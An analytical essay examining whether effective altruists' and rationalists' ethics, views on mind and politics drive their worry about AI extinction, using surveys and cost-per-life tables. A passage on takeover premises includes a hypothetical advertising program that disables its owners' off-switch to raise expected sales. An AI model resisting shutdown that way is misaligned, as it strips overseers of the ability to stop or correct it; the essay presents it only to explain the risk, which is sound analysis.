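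Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They mainly consider how a society should spend its money, and they use the good done by malaria nets as a rough upper limit on the near-term good that a given sum can do.

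A consequentialist can reject this argument. Some hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, so it is no loss if happy people never come to exist. A negative utilitarian, who gives priority to reducing suffering, may not regard an empty universe as a loss either. Others share the goal but doubt that preventing extinction is the only way to affect the far future. Alexandrie and Eden argue in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that in standard population models there are other ways. If another policy makes every later generation slightly larger or better off, its benefits also add up over the whole future.

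Many effective altruists do reject it. Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2024), in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, report that 46% of respondents in 2022 agreed that the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, while 37% disagreed. If 81% of respondents were still consequentialists, then at least 35% of all respondents were consequentialists who did not agree, which is about four in ten of the consequentialists.

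### Counting only people alive now

Suppose spending $1 billion cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.99%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 820,000 of them in expectation, at about $1,220 each, not counting anyone not yet born.

The answer depends on two factual assumptions, how large the risk is and how much of it the money removes.

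| Assumed extinction risk | Share of that risk $1 billion removes | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Living people saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 820,000 | $1,220 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 82,000 | $12,200 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 8,200 | $122,000 |
| 1 in a million | all of it | 0.0001 | 8,200 | $122,000 |

Scott Alexander (2022) estimates in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives. Saving that many through the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends would cost about $30 million, or roughly $4,300 a life. At that price, only the first row of the table beats these charities. To match them, the $1 billion would have to cut the risk by about 0.003 percentage points.

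The comparison makes extinction work look slightly better than it is, because malaria charities mostly save small children, who would lose more years of life than the average person. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post that counts only present people, assumes that each would lose 32.5 years on average. On that assumption, the work in the first row costs about $38 per year of life. If a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years, the charity costs about $72 per year of life, so the advantage of extinction work shrinks from more than three times to about twice. It shrinks further if the danger is decades away, because many people alive now will have died of other causes by then.

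Alexander's main point was that if AI might kill people now under fifty, along with everyone they know, it makes little sense to start persuading them by asking them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He thought the near-term and long-term arguments rarely lead to different actions. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued similarly, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, that reducing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

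Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, writes in Cold Takes' *debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"* that he cares about risks from AI mostly because they seem very large and very neglected, and that he would be less sure about working on them if they were small. The table supports this, since someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks money helps doesn't need longtermism to put AI first, while someone who puts it at one in a million does.

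Governments accept a much higher cost per life saved than charities do. American agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million. If the US government spent the same $1 billion and counted only the country's 340 million residents, it would save 34,000 of them in expectation, at about $29,000 each. The programme would still meet the agencies' standard if it were 300 times less effective.

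In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now, and that a policy based on it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They think the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would also lead governments to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

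They take the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. That is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion of a projected nine billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

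This argument depends heavily on the community's probability estimates, though not on its ethics. Ord is a prominent longtermist, and AI accounts for more than half of his total risk estimate. Without AI, the 1% falls to a little over 0.4%. Shulman and Thornley say that their own estimate for AI is close to Ord's, and that their conclusions often require only that the risks exceed a low value. That is plausible for governments, given the wide margin, but less so for a donor comparing AI research with mosquito nets.

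### How much work do the large numbers do?

According to Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the "astronomical scale" of the far future. Critics suspect that numbers this large could justify almost anything. The numbers also depend on an easily missed assumption about how safe humanity will be later.

Suppose 10 billion people are born in each later century, and humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every one of them. If humanity survives this century, it will survive an average of (1 − r) ÷ r more centuries. The next table adds the people born in those centuries to the example of $1 billion that cuts this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points.

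| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected later centuries | Future lives saved in expectation | Cost per future life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 million | $111 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 million | $10 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 10 billion | 10 cents |

If the risk stays at 10%, counting future people makes the spending about twelve times as valuable as counting only people alive today. It becomes thousands of times as valuable only if the risk almost disappears. To reach the higher figure, someone who thinks this century is very dangerous must also believe that later ones will be very safe. According to Alexander, a common version of this belief among longtermists is that advanced technology will either end civilisation or solve most of its problems within a hundred years. A critic who doubts this can accept longtermist ethics and still reject the astronomical numbers.

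*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds a related effect in an economic model of parents who care about their descendants. A higher risk of extinction makes them discount the future more, because their investments may benefit nobody, and having children does not protect them against this. Their incentive to prevent extinction therefore weakens as the risk grows. This effect also weakens longtermists' argument unless they assume that the effort they recommend will make the future safer.

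Few people think that future people count for nothing. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* gives the example of flood protection that would help residents in 2042, some of whom do not yet exist. A government that ignored future people would neglect ordinary projects like this one as well as extinction risk. Most people probably give future people some weight without thinking that their number should decide everything.

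### When the two arguments give different advice

MacAskill replied to Alexander that the agreement between longtermists and people who care mainly about the present is fragile. Advanced AI could bring enormous benefits to people alive today, perhaps including very long lives. Someone who cares only about those people, and thinks the risk is small in comparison, might want to build it faster.

Consequentialists can disagree about pausing AI development, depending on whether they count future people. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If safe AI would prevent most of those deaths, then by a rough calculation someone who counts only the living should accept a one-year delay only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A longtermist, who also counts future people, could accept the same delay for a cut of 0.01 points. Both may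 still agree that AI safety deserves more money.

Longtermists and people who count only the living would also value some precautions differently. Shulman and Thornley describe refuges that could help civilisation recover after a catastrophe as "pure longtermist goods", which do little for present people, and think governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay. Someone who counts only the living would see a catastrophe that kills 99% of people as almost as bad as one that kills everyone, whereas a longtermist would consider extinction far worse. Shared ethics may therefore influence which disasters members of the AI safety community study, even if it has little effect on whether they worry about AI.

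### Reasons that are not consequentialist

People who reject consequentialism may also put extinction first. A deontologist can object that developers have no right to expose everyone to a risk of death without their consent. This could support a stricter policy than consequentialism does, because benefits to other people, however large, would not make up for the violation. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord also appeals to a duty to past generations not to squander the civilisation they handed down. He thinks that, on many moral views, it would be especially bad for a generation to end humanity, and worth much extra effort to avoid.

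People also don't have to be consequentialists to care about how many lives are saved. In the philosophers' survey, 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, about twice as many as leaned towards consequentialism. Only 22% would push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Spending money on AI safety is usually more like diverting the trolley, since it doesn't require harming anyone as a means of saving others.

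A non-consequentialist can still deny that AI extinction risk should come first, for example by arguing that people may favour those close to them, or that repairing past injustices comes before benefiting the unborn. Consequentialism makes it harder to give such reasons independent weight. Its most likely effect is to lead people to compare AI extinction risk directly with every other cause and prioritise whichever seems to do the most good.

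### Which traits and ideas predict support?

In the 2024 EA Survey, about 70% of respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and a similar share rated global health and poverty that highly. Slightly more respondents gave AI risk the top rating, 35% against 30%. Ballan reports that engagement with the movement was by far the strongest predictor of priorities, and that highly engaged respondents rated AI higher. Sex made much less difference, though women and non-binary respondents rated climate change, mental health and poverty somewhat higher than men did.

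Respondents also rated AI risk higher if they endorsed longtermism, accepted low-probability, high-impact projects, were roughly risk-neutral, or thought that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds. Those who rated AI risk higher tended to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts. These views had little relation to support for work on biosecurity or nuclear security.

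Concern for future generations probably isn't enough to explain the interest in AI, because it should then also predict concern about engineered pandemics, which could cause extinction too. Longtermists probably have additional reasons to focus on AI, such as a belief that it is more likely to cause extinction, or that digital minds could be part of a good future. The rejection of deference to experts suggests another reason, which concerns whom people trust rather than what they value.

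In the earlier edition, which used 2022 data, Elsey and Moss averaged the same four ideas into one score. It had a correlation of 0.55 with giving longtermist causes priority over near-term ones, and accounted for 30% of the variation. Part of this correlation is almost automatic, since people who say that the long-term future matters most will naturally favour causes meant to protect it. Engagement, being male, being white and being younger also predicted a longtermist priority when they analysed these and several other traits together.

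Neither analysis included moral theory as a predictor, so neither tested whether consequentialists care more about AI. The closest available measure is neutrality towards risk, because someone who simply maximises expected good will accept a high chance of achieving nothing in return for a small chance of achieving a great deal. In 2022, only 37% of respondents endorsed risk neutrality, and 41% did not. If the movement consisted of people who reason this way, more of them should have endorsed it.

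### Do effective altruists support longtermism?

The debate between Rethink Priorities and AE Studio over their surveys was partly about longtermism. AE Studio concluded that effective altruists were "lukewarm" about it, because about 30% had a positive view of the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and about 35% did not.

Rethink Priorities replied that the effective altruism movement is divided over longtermism rather than lukewarm about it. In its own data, opinions formed two clusters, one tending to agree with longtermism and the other to disagree, and highly engaged members leaned towards agreement. AE Studio objected that Rethink Priorities had surveyed a broader group that included less active members. Rethink Priorities then looked separately at more than 500 people who worked at effective altruism organisations and more than 800 who did direct work on a cause. Both groups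 gave their highest priority to AI risk and biosecurity.

Rethink Priorities and AE Studio had also measured different attitudes. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, someone may accept longtermism in the abstract, think that AI deserves the most money, and still have no view on whether the movement should have shifted. AE Studio's question about the shift therefore can't show whether people hold the first two views. Both organisations accepted that a significant minority thinks the movement has gone too far towards AI and longtermism. AE Studio said it was considering replacing the word "lukewarm".

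Rethink Priorities has the stronger case about the movement as a whole. Because AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers separately, its sample of effective altruists left out many of those most likely to put AI first. AE Studio's result is better evidence that longtermism has not persuaded people working on poverty or animal welfare, which weakens the claim that the movement has a single moral outlook.

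### How important, and how likely?

How much priority people give to AI extinction risk depends on how likely they think extinction is, how much they think effort would reduce the risk, and how bad they think extinction would be. Ethics directly affects only the last judgment. A longtermist who puts the risk at 1% and someone who cares only about people alive today and puts it at 30% may both make AI their first priority, for different reasons. Survey questions about priorities alone cannot distinguish these two people, and most of the EA Survey evidence comes from such questions.

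Consequentialism itself gives no reason to think that AI systems will escape human control, but a person's ethics could still affect how likely they think extinction is. People who think extinction would be uniquely bad may read more about it, spend more time with others who fear it, or take up a career that gives them reasons to go on believing in the risk. The extra reading could make their estimates more accurate, while the social ties and career could make them less accurate.

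Ethics could affect how likely people think AI extinction is, how much it matters to them, or both. Researchers could separate these effects by asking people for their own probability estimates, then telling everyone to assume the same risk, such as 1%, and asking how much of a budget they would spend on reducing it. If consequentialists and others gave similar estimates but divided the budget differently, ethics would be affecting only how much the danger matters to them.

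The 2024 LessWrong census already allows a rough version of the first comparison, because it asked about both moral views and the chance of a global catastrophe, and its organiser shares the answers of respondents who consent. But only 236 people answered the catastrophe question, and their estimates varied so widely that the comparison would reliably detect only a gap of about 12 percentage points or more between consequentialists and everyone else. The question also covered every cause of catastrophe, so a gap might reflect views about pandemics or nuclear war as much as views about AI.

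## Do shared views about the nature of mind lead to worry about AI?

Rationalists seem more inclined than professional philosophers to think that a suitable program could have a mind. This probably made it easier for them to take AI risk seriously before machines could do much. But the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is about what AI systems can do, and someone can accept it while denying that any machine will think or feel. Views about the mind matter more to how bad people think a catastrophe would be than to whether they think one could happen.

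Physicalists hold that everything, including the mind, is physical. Computationalists hold that thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitable program could think regardless of the hardware it ran on. A physicalist can reject computationalism, for example by holding that only living brain tissue can produce a mind.

### What the Sequences taught

Yudkowsky argued for both views in the Sequences. *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) replies to a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers made famous. A philosophical zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that behaves identically but has no experiences. Chalmers argued that if zombies are possible, the physical facts about people don't settle whether they are conscious, so consciousness must be something beyond the physical. Yudkowsky answered that a zombie copy of Chalmers would write the same books about the mystery of consciousness.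 Consciousness would then play no part in explaining why Chalmers writes about it, and he would be right only by an extraordinary coincidence.

*How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008) applies the computational view to ordinary confusions. People can know every feature of an odd object and still feel there is a further question about which category it really belongs to. Yudkowsky suggested that this feeling comes from the way the brain computes. The brain may use something like a network with a central unit for the category, and that unit can stay undecided after the brain has settled every feature. Readers who learned to approach philosophy this way would find it natural to think that a machine could reason too.

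Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, however, doesn't depend on either view. He defines it roughly as the ability to steer the future efficiently towards preferred outcomes in many domains. A machine could meet this definition without being conscious.

### What the surveys measured

The LessWrong census has included questions about several beliefs related to physicalism, but not about physicalism itself. The table gives the median probability that respondents assigned to each statement, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

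| Statement | An early census | 2024 census |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0% (0–1%) | 1% (0–20%) |
| The supernatural exists, or supernatural events have occurred | 0% (0–1%) | 0.1% (0–5%) |
| We are living in a simulation | 5% (0.23–33%) | 15% (2–40%) |
| An average person frozen today will be revived | 10% (1–30%) | 10% (3–30%) |

Respondents were mostly atheists, and most gave God and the supernatural a very low probability. In 2024, however, a quarter put the probability of God at 20% or more. Some of them may have been thinking of the simulation question, since anyone who built a simulated universe would be a kind of god to its inhabitants. The early census defined the supernatural as "ontologically basic mental entities", meaning minds that are not made of anything simpler, which is close to asking whether physicalism is false. The 2024 version asked about events involving God, ghosts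 or magic, so it is a poorer measure of physicalism.

Answers to the simulation question are some evidence of whether respondents are computationalists. Simulated people could have experiences only if computation can produce experiences, so respondents who thought we might well be in a simulation are probably computationalists. A low answer is little evidence that a respondent isn't one, because a computationalist may doubt that anybody would run such a simulation.

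Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Signing up is a poor test of whether members act on physicalism, because the chance of revival also depends on the future of medicine and on whether civilisation survives. *LessWrong and cryonics* reports that in the 2012 census, a sixth of long-standing members had signed up and no newcomers had, even though the long-standing members gave cryonics a lower chance of working. In 2024, 5.0% of respondents had signed up or were finishing the paperwork.

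A LessWrong member asked about consciousness in *3 question survey what does lw think about consciousness*. About half of respondents chose "reductionist functionalism", according to the organiser's summary in *consciousness mini survey results*. This view ties consciousness to the algorithms that matter carries out, so a rock is not conscious, but a digital simulation of a human brain probably would be. Illusionism, the view that consciousness doesn't exist or exists only as an abstraction, had decent support. Few respondents favoured idealism, the view that consciousness is more fundamental than matter. Most thought that the laws of physics, perhaps with refinements, fully describe how matter behaves.

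At least one reader disliked the poll's list of "isms" so much that they did not answer. Another pointed out that it had no option for materialists who think that what a mind is made of matters as well as its algorithm, so the poll may have counted some of them as functionalists. These are the physicalists most likely to deny that computers can be conscious.

Philosophers are more divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 51.9% of those who answered leaned towards physicalism and 32.1% against it. On consciousness, 33.0% favoured functionalism, compared with about half of the LessWrong poll. When asked which groups have some conscious members, 39.2% included future AI systems, 26.8% rejected them, and only 3.4% included the AI systems of the time. The comparison with LessWrong is loose, because the questions offered different options and the two groups use words differently. In *[Poll] Less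 Wrong and Mainstream Philosophy*, an older attempt to put the philosophers' questions to LessWrong readers, one contributor warned that a philosopher who rejects "reductionism" may well be a strict reductionist in LessWrong's sense.

Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the philosophers' answer about future AI systems. The 59 forecasters expected 52.7%, about 13 points too high. Metaculus is popular with rationalists, and the forecasters may have assumed that philosophers were more like them than they are, though one wrong prediction is weak evidence of this.

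Not all rationalists regard the matter as settled, either. *three consistent positions for computationalists* is part of a LessWrong debate about what computationalists should believe. The two most popular replies to the survey behind it said nobody yet knows enough to choose an answer. One compared the survey to asking a crowd about the structure of DNA before Watson and Crick.

### Which premises need a view about the mind?

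The argument for AI takeover has three main premises.

| Premise | What it requires | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can become highly capable | A machine can produce the results that people produce by thinking | The mind contributes something to those results that no machine can supply or replace |
| Capability does not bring good aims | A system can be good at achieving things without caring about people | Any sufficiently good reasoner discovers what is right and acts on it |
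| Capable systems may act against people | Some systems will choose actions by their expected results | Developers build only systems that don't choose in this way, or always keep control of them |

Computationalism supports the first premise, because if thinking is computation, then some program can do it. But the premise requires only that a program can produce the same code, plans or messages as a thinker. Many dualists, who believe that the mind is not physical, can accept that. Epiphenomenalists, for example, believe that matter gives rise to consciousness but consciousness has no effects. If so, the physical workings of the brain account for everything people do, and a machine could do the same without being conscious.

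Interactionists have more reason to object, since they believe that the mind changes what the body does. If they are right, human intelligence may depend on something that computers lack. The organiser of the LessWrong poll thought interactionism would mean that the known laws of physics fail whenever someone makes a decision. But even if people solve problems with an immaterial mind, machines may be able to solve them another way. Interactionists would also have to show that the tasks that make AI dangerous, such as writing software or deceiving people, require an immaterial mind.

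For the second premise, beliefs about morality matter more than beliefs about the mind. In the philosophers' survey, 62.1% leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. A realist might hope that a very intelligent system would discover those facts and behave well, but this also requires moral judgments to motivate those who make them. Philosophers are almost evenly split on whether moral judgments necessarily do this, with 41.0% leaning towards yes and 39.3% towards no. The system must also make real moral judgments, which computationalists can grant more easily than their opponents. A religious person who thinks conscience belongs to the soul has an extra reason to expect a machine to have no conscience.

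The third premise doesn't require a machine with desires. Suppose a program manages a shop's advertising and always picks the plan with the highest expected sales. It would make 1,000 sales in a full year, but there is a 20% chance that the owners will switch it off halfway through, after 500. If it leaves the switch alone, expected sales are 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 500 = 900. If disabling the switch takes effort worth ten sales, that plan yields 990, so the program picks it whether or not it feels anything.

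The computer scientist Stuart Russell likewise argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger comes from competence, not consciousness. The shop example does assume that the program ranks its actions by their results and that the owners failed to rule out tampering. Many real systems don't work so simply, and whether future ones will resemble the shop's program is an engineering question on which physicalists disagree.

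### Philosophical objections to machine intelligence

John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument against thinking machines. In it, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers are fluent, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. In the philosophers' survey, 67.1% agreed that the case involves no understanding and 17.8% disagreed.

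The Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are good. If someone passed in a question about breaking into a bank's computers, the room would return instructions that worked. Yet in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that fear of computers turning on people is misplaced because computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations of their own. The shop's program has no desires in Searle's sense either, but it still disables the switch. Searle's point would bear on capability only if systems without real understanding always failed in unfamiliar situations. The Chinese room does not establish that they do, though researchers can test the claim.

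Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people rely on bodily skill and a feel for what matters in a situation, which nobody can write down as a complete set of rules. AI researchers at the time mostly wrote rules by hand, and many of their projects failed in the ways he described. Modern systems learn from huge numbers of examples, so their success is compatible with his criticism of the older approach. Dreyfus later accepted that learning networks avoided some of his objections, but doubted that they would generalise as people do without a similar body and similar needs.

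Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith went further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They treat the mind as part of the living body and are not dualists. They argue that the body and brain form a complex system whose parts and rules of interaction keep changing, and that mathematicians can't model such systems accurately enough to predict or reproduce their behaviour. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, they conclude that it can't match general human intelligence. They also argue that machines will not master language or social interaction.

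By late 2026, AI systems could hold fluent conversations on almost any subject. They often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These abilities count heavily against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about language and, for intellectual work, against Dreyfus's later doubts. The mistake was probably to assume that nobody can match what the brain does because nobody can model it accurately. AI systems learned to do much of the brain's work without developers modelling it accurately.

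Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger for open-ended social life. A proof is either valid or not, but someone who runs a company or an army for years has to deal with rivals who adapt. An AI takeover would probably require that kind of skill, and success in mathematics is weaker evidence that machines can acquire it. Conversation is closer to it, because people also respond unpredictably there, and machines have learned to cope.

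### Dualists who worry, physicalists who don't

Some prominent people who reject physicalism or computationalism take the danger from AI seriously, which is evidence that views about the mind do not decide views about AI. David Chalmers, for example, rejects physicalism. His *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) argues that machines far more intelligent than people may well arrive within centuries, and discusses how people might limit the danger by shaping the machines' values or by first confining them to a simulated world. He does think that a machine organised like a brain would be conscious, so his concern about AI comes without physicalism but with something like computationalism.

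In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), Vatican officials insisted that AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it. They also noted researchers' fears that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival, and wrote that the danger deserves serious attention. Their concern is about weapons, but it does not depend on machines understanding anything. Most Americans are religious, and polls find far more Americans concerned than excited about AI, though believers may not share the Vatican's reasons.

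Some committed physicalists, however, think the community's fears are mistaken. Steven Pinker defended the computational theory of mind in *How the Mind Works* (1997), then argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, which evolution gave to people but engineers need not give to machines. He accepts that machines can think but disputes the second and third premises. Daniel Dennett, another physicalist, wrote in 2015 that the real danger was people handing authority to machines that did not understand what they were doing.

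These few well-known people show that each view can exist without the other, but not how strongly the views go together in general. The link was probably strongest in the 2000s, when no machine had broad abilities and the first premise rested on philosophy. Computationalists had a reason to accept that premise and many other people had none, which would have made computationalists more common among the first members. Their fears could still have been sound or unsound. Now that people can see what AI systems do, views about the mind should have less influence on who worries. If so, recent recruits should hold more varied views about the mind than early members did. A census with a direct question about consciousness could test this.

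### Digital minds and a future without people

Views about the mind have a bigger effect on what people think is at stake. Members of the community write a lot about digital minds, artificial systems that might matter morally for their own sake. Computationalism is close to essential for taking this possibility seriously. *implementational considerations for digital consciousness* argues that brains and computers share an abstract organisation but not their materials, so anyone who thinks the organisation is unimportant has little reason to expect conscious computers. It also says that consciousness may depend on how a system implements its computations.

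Some of the community's research starts from such views. A report for Open Philanthropy on which beings are conscious assumed physicalism, functionalism and illusionism from the outset, and these assumptions could change its answer. The community is not unanimous, however. A post on the EA Forum, *abandoning functionalism some intuition pumps*, argues against functionalism. One reader there suspected that the debate would end with everyone agreeing about what they can observe but not about what it means.

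Estimates of whether machines are or will be conscious vary widely. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin cite a 2023 expert report that found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing AI systems. They also cite Chalmers, who suggested that year that the language models of the time had a 5–10% chance of being conscious. Parrack writes in *Digital Minds*, a guide updated in May 2026, that most surveyed experts gave at least even odds that AI systems with subjective experience could emerge by 2050. People who become experts on digital minds probably tend to think them possible, so their odds may be higher than other researchers would give.

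Whether an AI system matters morally may not depend on consciousness either. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* contrasts philosophers who base moral standing on consciousness with others who base it on certain kinds of desire or agency. On the second view, an AI system could matter morally without feeling anything.

Philosophers are similarly divided about uploading, the replacement of a person's brain with a digital copy. In their survey, 27.5% thought the person would survive and 54.2% thought the person would die. If everybody uploaded, the first group would say that humanity had survived in a new form, and the second would say that everyone had died and left copies. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had occurred, even if they agreed about all the events.

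The same problem arises if AI systems replace people altogether. Suppose someone values a good human future at 100, a future of conscious AI systems at 40 and a future of unconscious ones at zero. If they are 90% sure the AI systems would be conscious, they expect the replacement to be worth 36, a loss of 64. If they are only 10% sure, the loss is 96. Computationalism would make them more confident that the AI systems would be conscious, so a takeover would seem less bad.

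Believing that machines could be conscious can also make an AI takeover seem worse. Someone who thinks enormous numbers of digital minds could live good lives might value a future that people manage well at 1,000 instead of 100, so a takeover would be a much larger loss. The 2024 EA Survey found a link between valuing digital minds and rating AI risk higher, which fits this effect better than the opposite one, though an interest in AI could have led respondents to both opinions. Neither effect matters to someone who cares only about people alive now, because a takeover that kills everyone is equally bad by their values whether or not the remaining machines are conscious.

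## Does the near absence of conservatives narrow the community's views?

The near absence of conservatives probably narrows the community's choice of problems and remedies more than its estimates of the danger. Research on other fields suggests that political uniformity affects which questions people ask and how they describe their opponents. There is much less evidence that it makes their findings false. The community includes many libertarians as well as people on the left, and the two groups often disagree about government, but it has very few people who put tradition, religion or nation first.

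### How shared politics could distort judgment

Shared politics could affect the questions people ask and limit the remedies they consider. If everyone in a group sees companies as the main source of danger, nobody may ask what a government could do with the powers it gains by regulating them. Someone who distrusts regulators may think first of lawsuits, insurance or competition between American states, while a group without such people may go straight to a licensing agency. People also tend to check unwelcome findings more carefully than welcome ones. If a study suggests that a new safety law is working, the law's supporters may accept the result quickly, while an opponent would look for flaws.

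### The case of social psychology

The fullest version of this argument concerns social psychology. In a 2012 survey, 85% of respondents from the field were liberal and 6% were conservative. Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2015), in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, argued that this imbalance had let liberal values into research methods, steered researchers away from unwelcome topics and produced misleading portraits of both liberals and conservatives. One of their examples is a study of people who deny environmental realities. It counted agreement with the statement that the Earth has plenty of natural resources "if we just learn how to develop them" as denying that growth has limits. But someone can agree with that statement and still think resources are finite. A survey that treated "people will learn to control advanced AI" as denial of AI risk would make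 the same mistake.

Duarte and colleagues limited their claim to politically charged subjects, such as race, inequality and the study of conservatives, and thought many other areas were unaffected. By that standard, AI safety researchers' politics should matter little when they test whether a model deceives people, but could matter a good deal when they judge whether governments can be trusted to control such models.

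In American surveys from the mid-2000s, conservatives were about as common as liberals among academics in computer science and engineering. If that is still true, the community is unusual even compared with the professions it recruits from most. But those surveys are about twenty years old and covered professors, not young researchers at companies.

*Political diversity in social psychology* (Crawford, 2015) summarises the 33 commentaries the journal published and the team's reply. No commentator denied that political uniformity could distort a science in principle, but many doubted that recruiting conservatives would help. Andrew Gelman and Neil Gross had seen no evidence that social sciences with more politically varied workforces generally produce better research. Peter Ditto and colleagues argued that liberals and conservatives are both biased, and that the bias often gets worse as people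 become more sophisticated reasoners. They thought more conservatives might broaden the questions researchers ask without bringing the field to the truth any sooner. Duarte's team accepted that researchers can sometimes correct their own bias, but expected a left-wing tilt to persist because some of them can't.

Gelman and Gross's objection also applies to critics of the AI safety community who infer bad judgment from its membership alone.

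### Tests of political bias in research

*Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* was a later attempt to measure the harm directly. Doctoral students and members of the public, from across the political spectrum, rated the slant of 194 psychology articles whose studies other researchers had repeated. Liberal findings replicated as well as conservative ones, though there was modest evidence that strongly slanted findings of either kind replicated less well. This is reassuring about the reliability of the results, but repeating a study would not expose a loaded question like the one about natural resources, because people would probably answer it the same way again.

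*Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* (Viganola, Eitan and colleagues, 2018) reports how 2,560 people rated 306 politically relevant abstracts from social psychology conferences. The abstracts more often treated conservatives than liberals as something to explain, and described conservatives more negatively. The gaps were fairly small, at 0.21 and 0.33 standard deviations, and liberal and conservative raters agreed on their direction. A separate group of 198 people, nearly all academics, had overestimated the gaps, predicting 0.41 and 0.45. The ratings can't show whether the negative descriptions were unfair or accurate.

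Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, claimed that researchers' views on immigration had biased their results. They examined an earlier experiment in which 71 teams of researchers used the same data to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. They found that teams in favour of immigration produced more positive estimates than teams against it, mostly because the two sides analysed the data differently. The gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates, but it appeared only after they adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines.

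Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, replied that the coding of disciplines had effectively excluded four teams whose 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis. When they put those teams back, the link was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, the link appeared in only three of the 84 analyses they ran. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied making a coding error and stood by their conclusions. Because the result depends so heavily on one way of sorting the teams, it is weak evidence of bias, though that doesn't prove the researchers were unbiased.

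The dispute also shows that bias is hard to study in a politically lopsided field. Borjas and Breznau wrote in City Journal that fewer than one in ten of the researchers wanted stricter immigration laws, so a handful of teams could decide the result. Similarly, the four conservatives in AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers are too few to show whether conservatives in the field think differently about AI.

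### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

The best evidence that political variety can help comes from Wikipedia. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied more than 230,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) by comparing how much the editor had written in articles about American liberalism and in articles about American conservatism. They used the variance of those scores to measure how politically mixed an article's editors were. An automated system graded the articles' quality from "stub" to "featured article".

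Articles whose editors were more politically mixed had higher grades, even after the researchers allowed for length, number of edits and the editors' experience. An increase of one unit in the variance of the editors' politics multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6 for political articles, 2.1 for social issues and 1.9 for science. One unit is a large increase, equal to the difference between a team with identical politics and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the effect scales as the model assumes, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12% for political articles and about 3% for the others.

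The way editors discussed the articles may explain why mixed teams did well. Editors on those teams argued at greater length but with fewer hostile outbursts, kept to a narrower set of subjects and cited Wikipedia's rules more often. One of those rules requires a neutral point of view, which gives opponents a shared standard to appeal to. LessWrong and the EA Forum also have public comments, but their writers don't have to produce a single text that both sides can accept.

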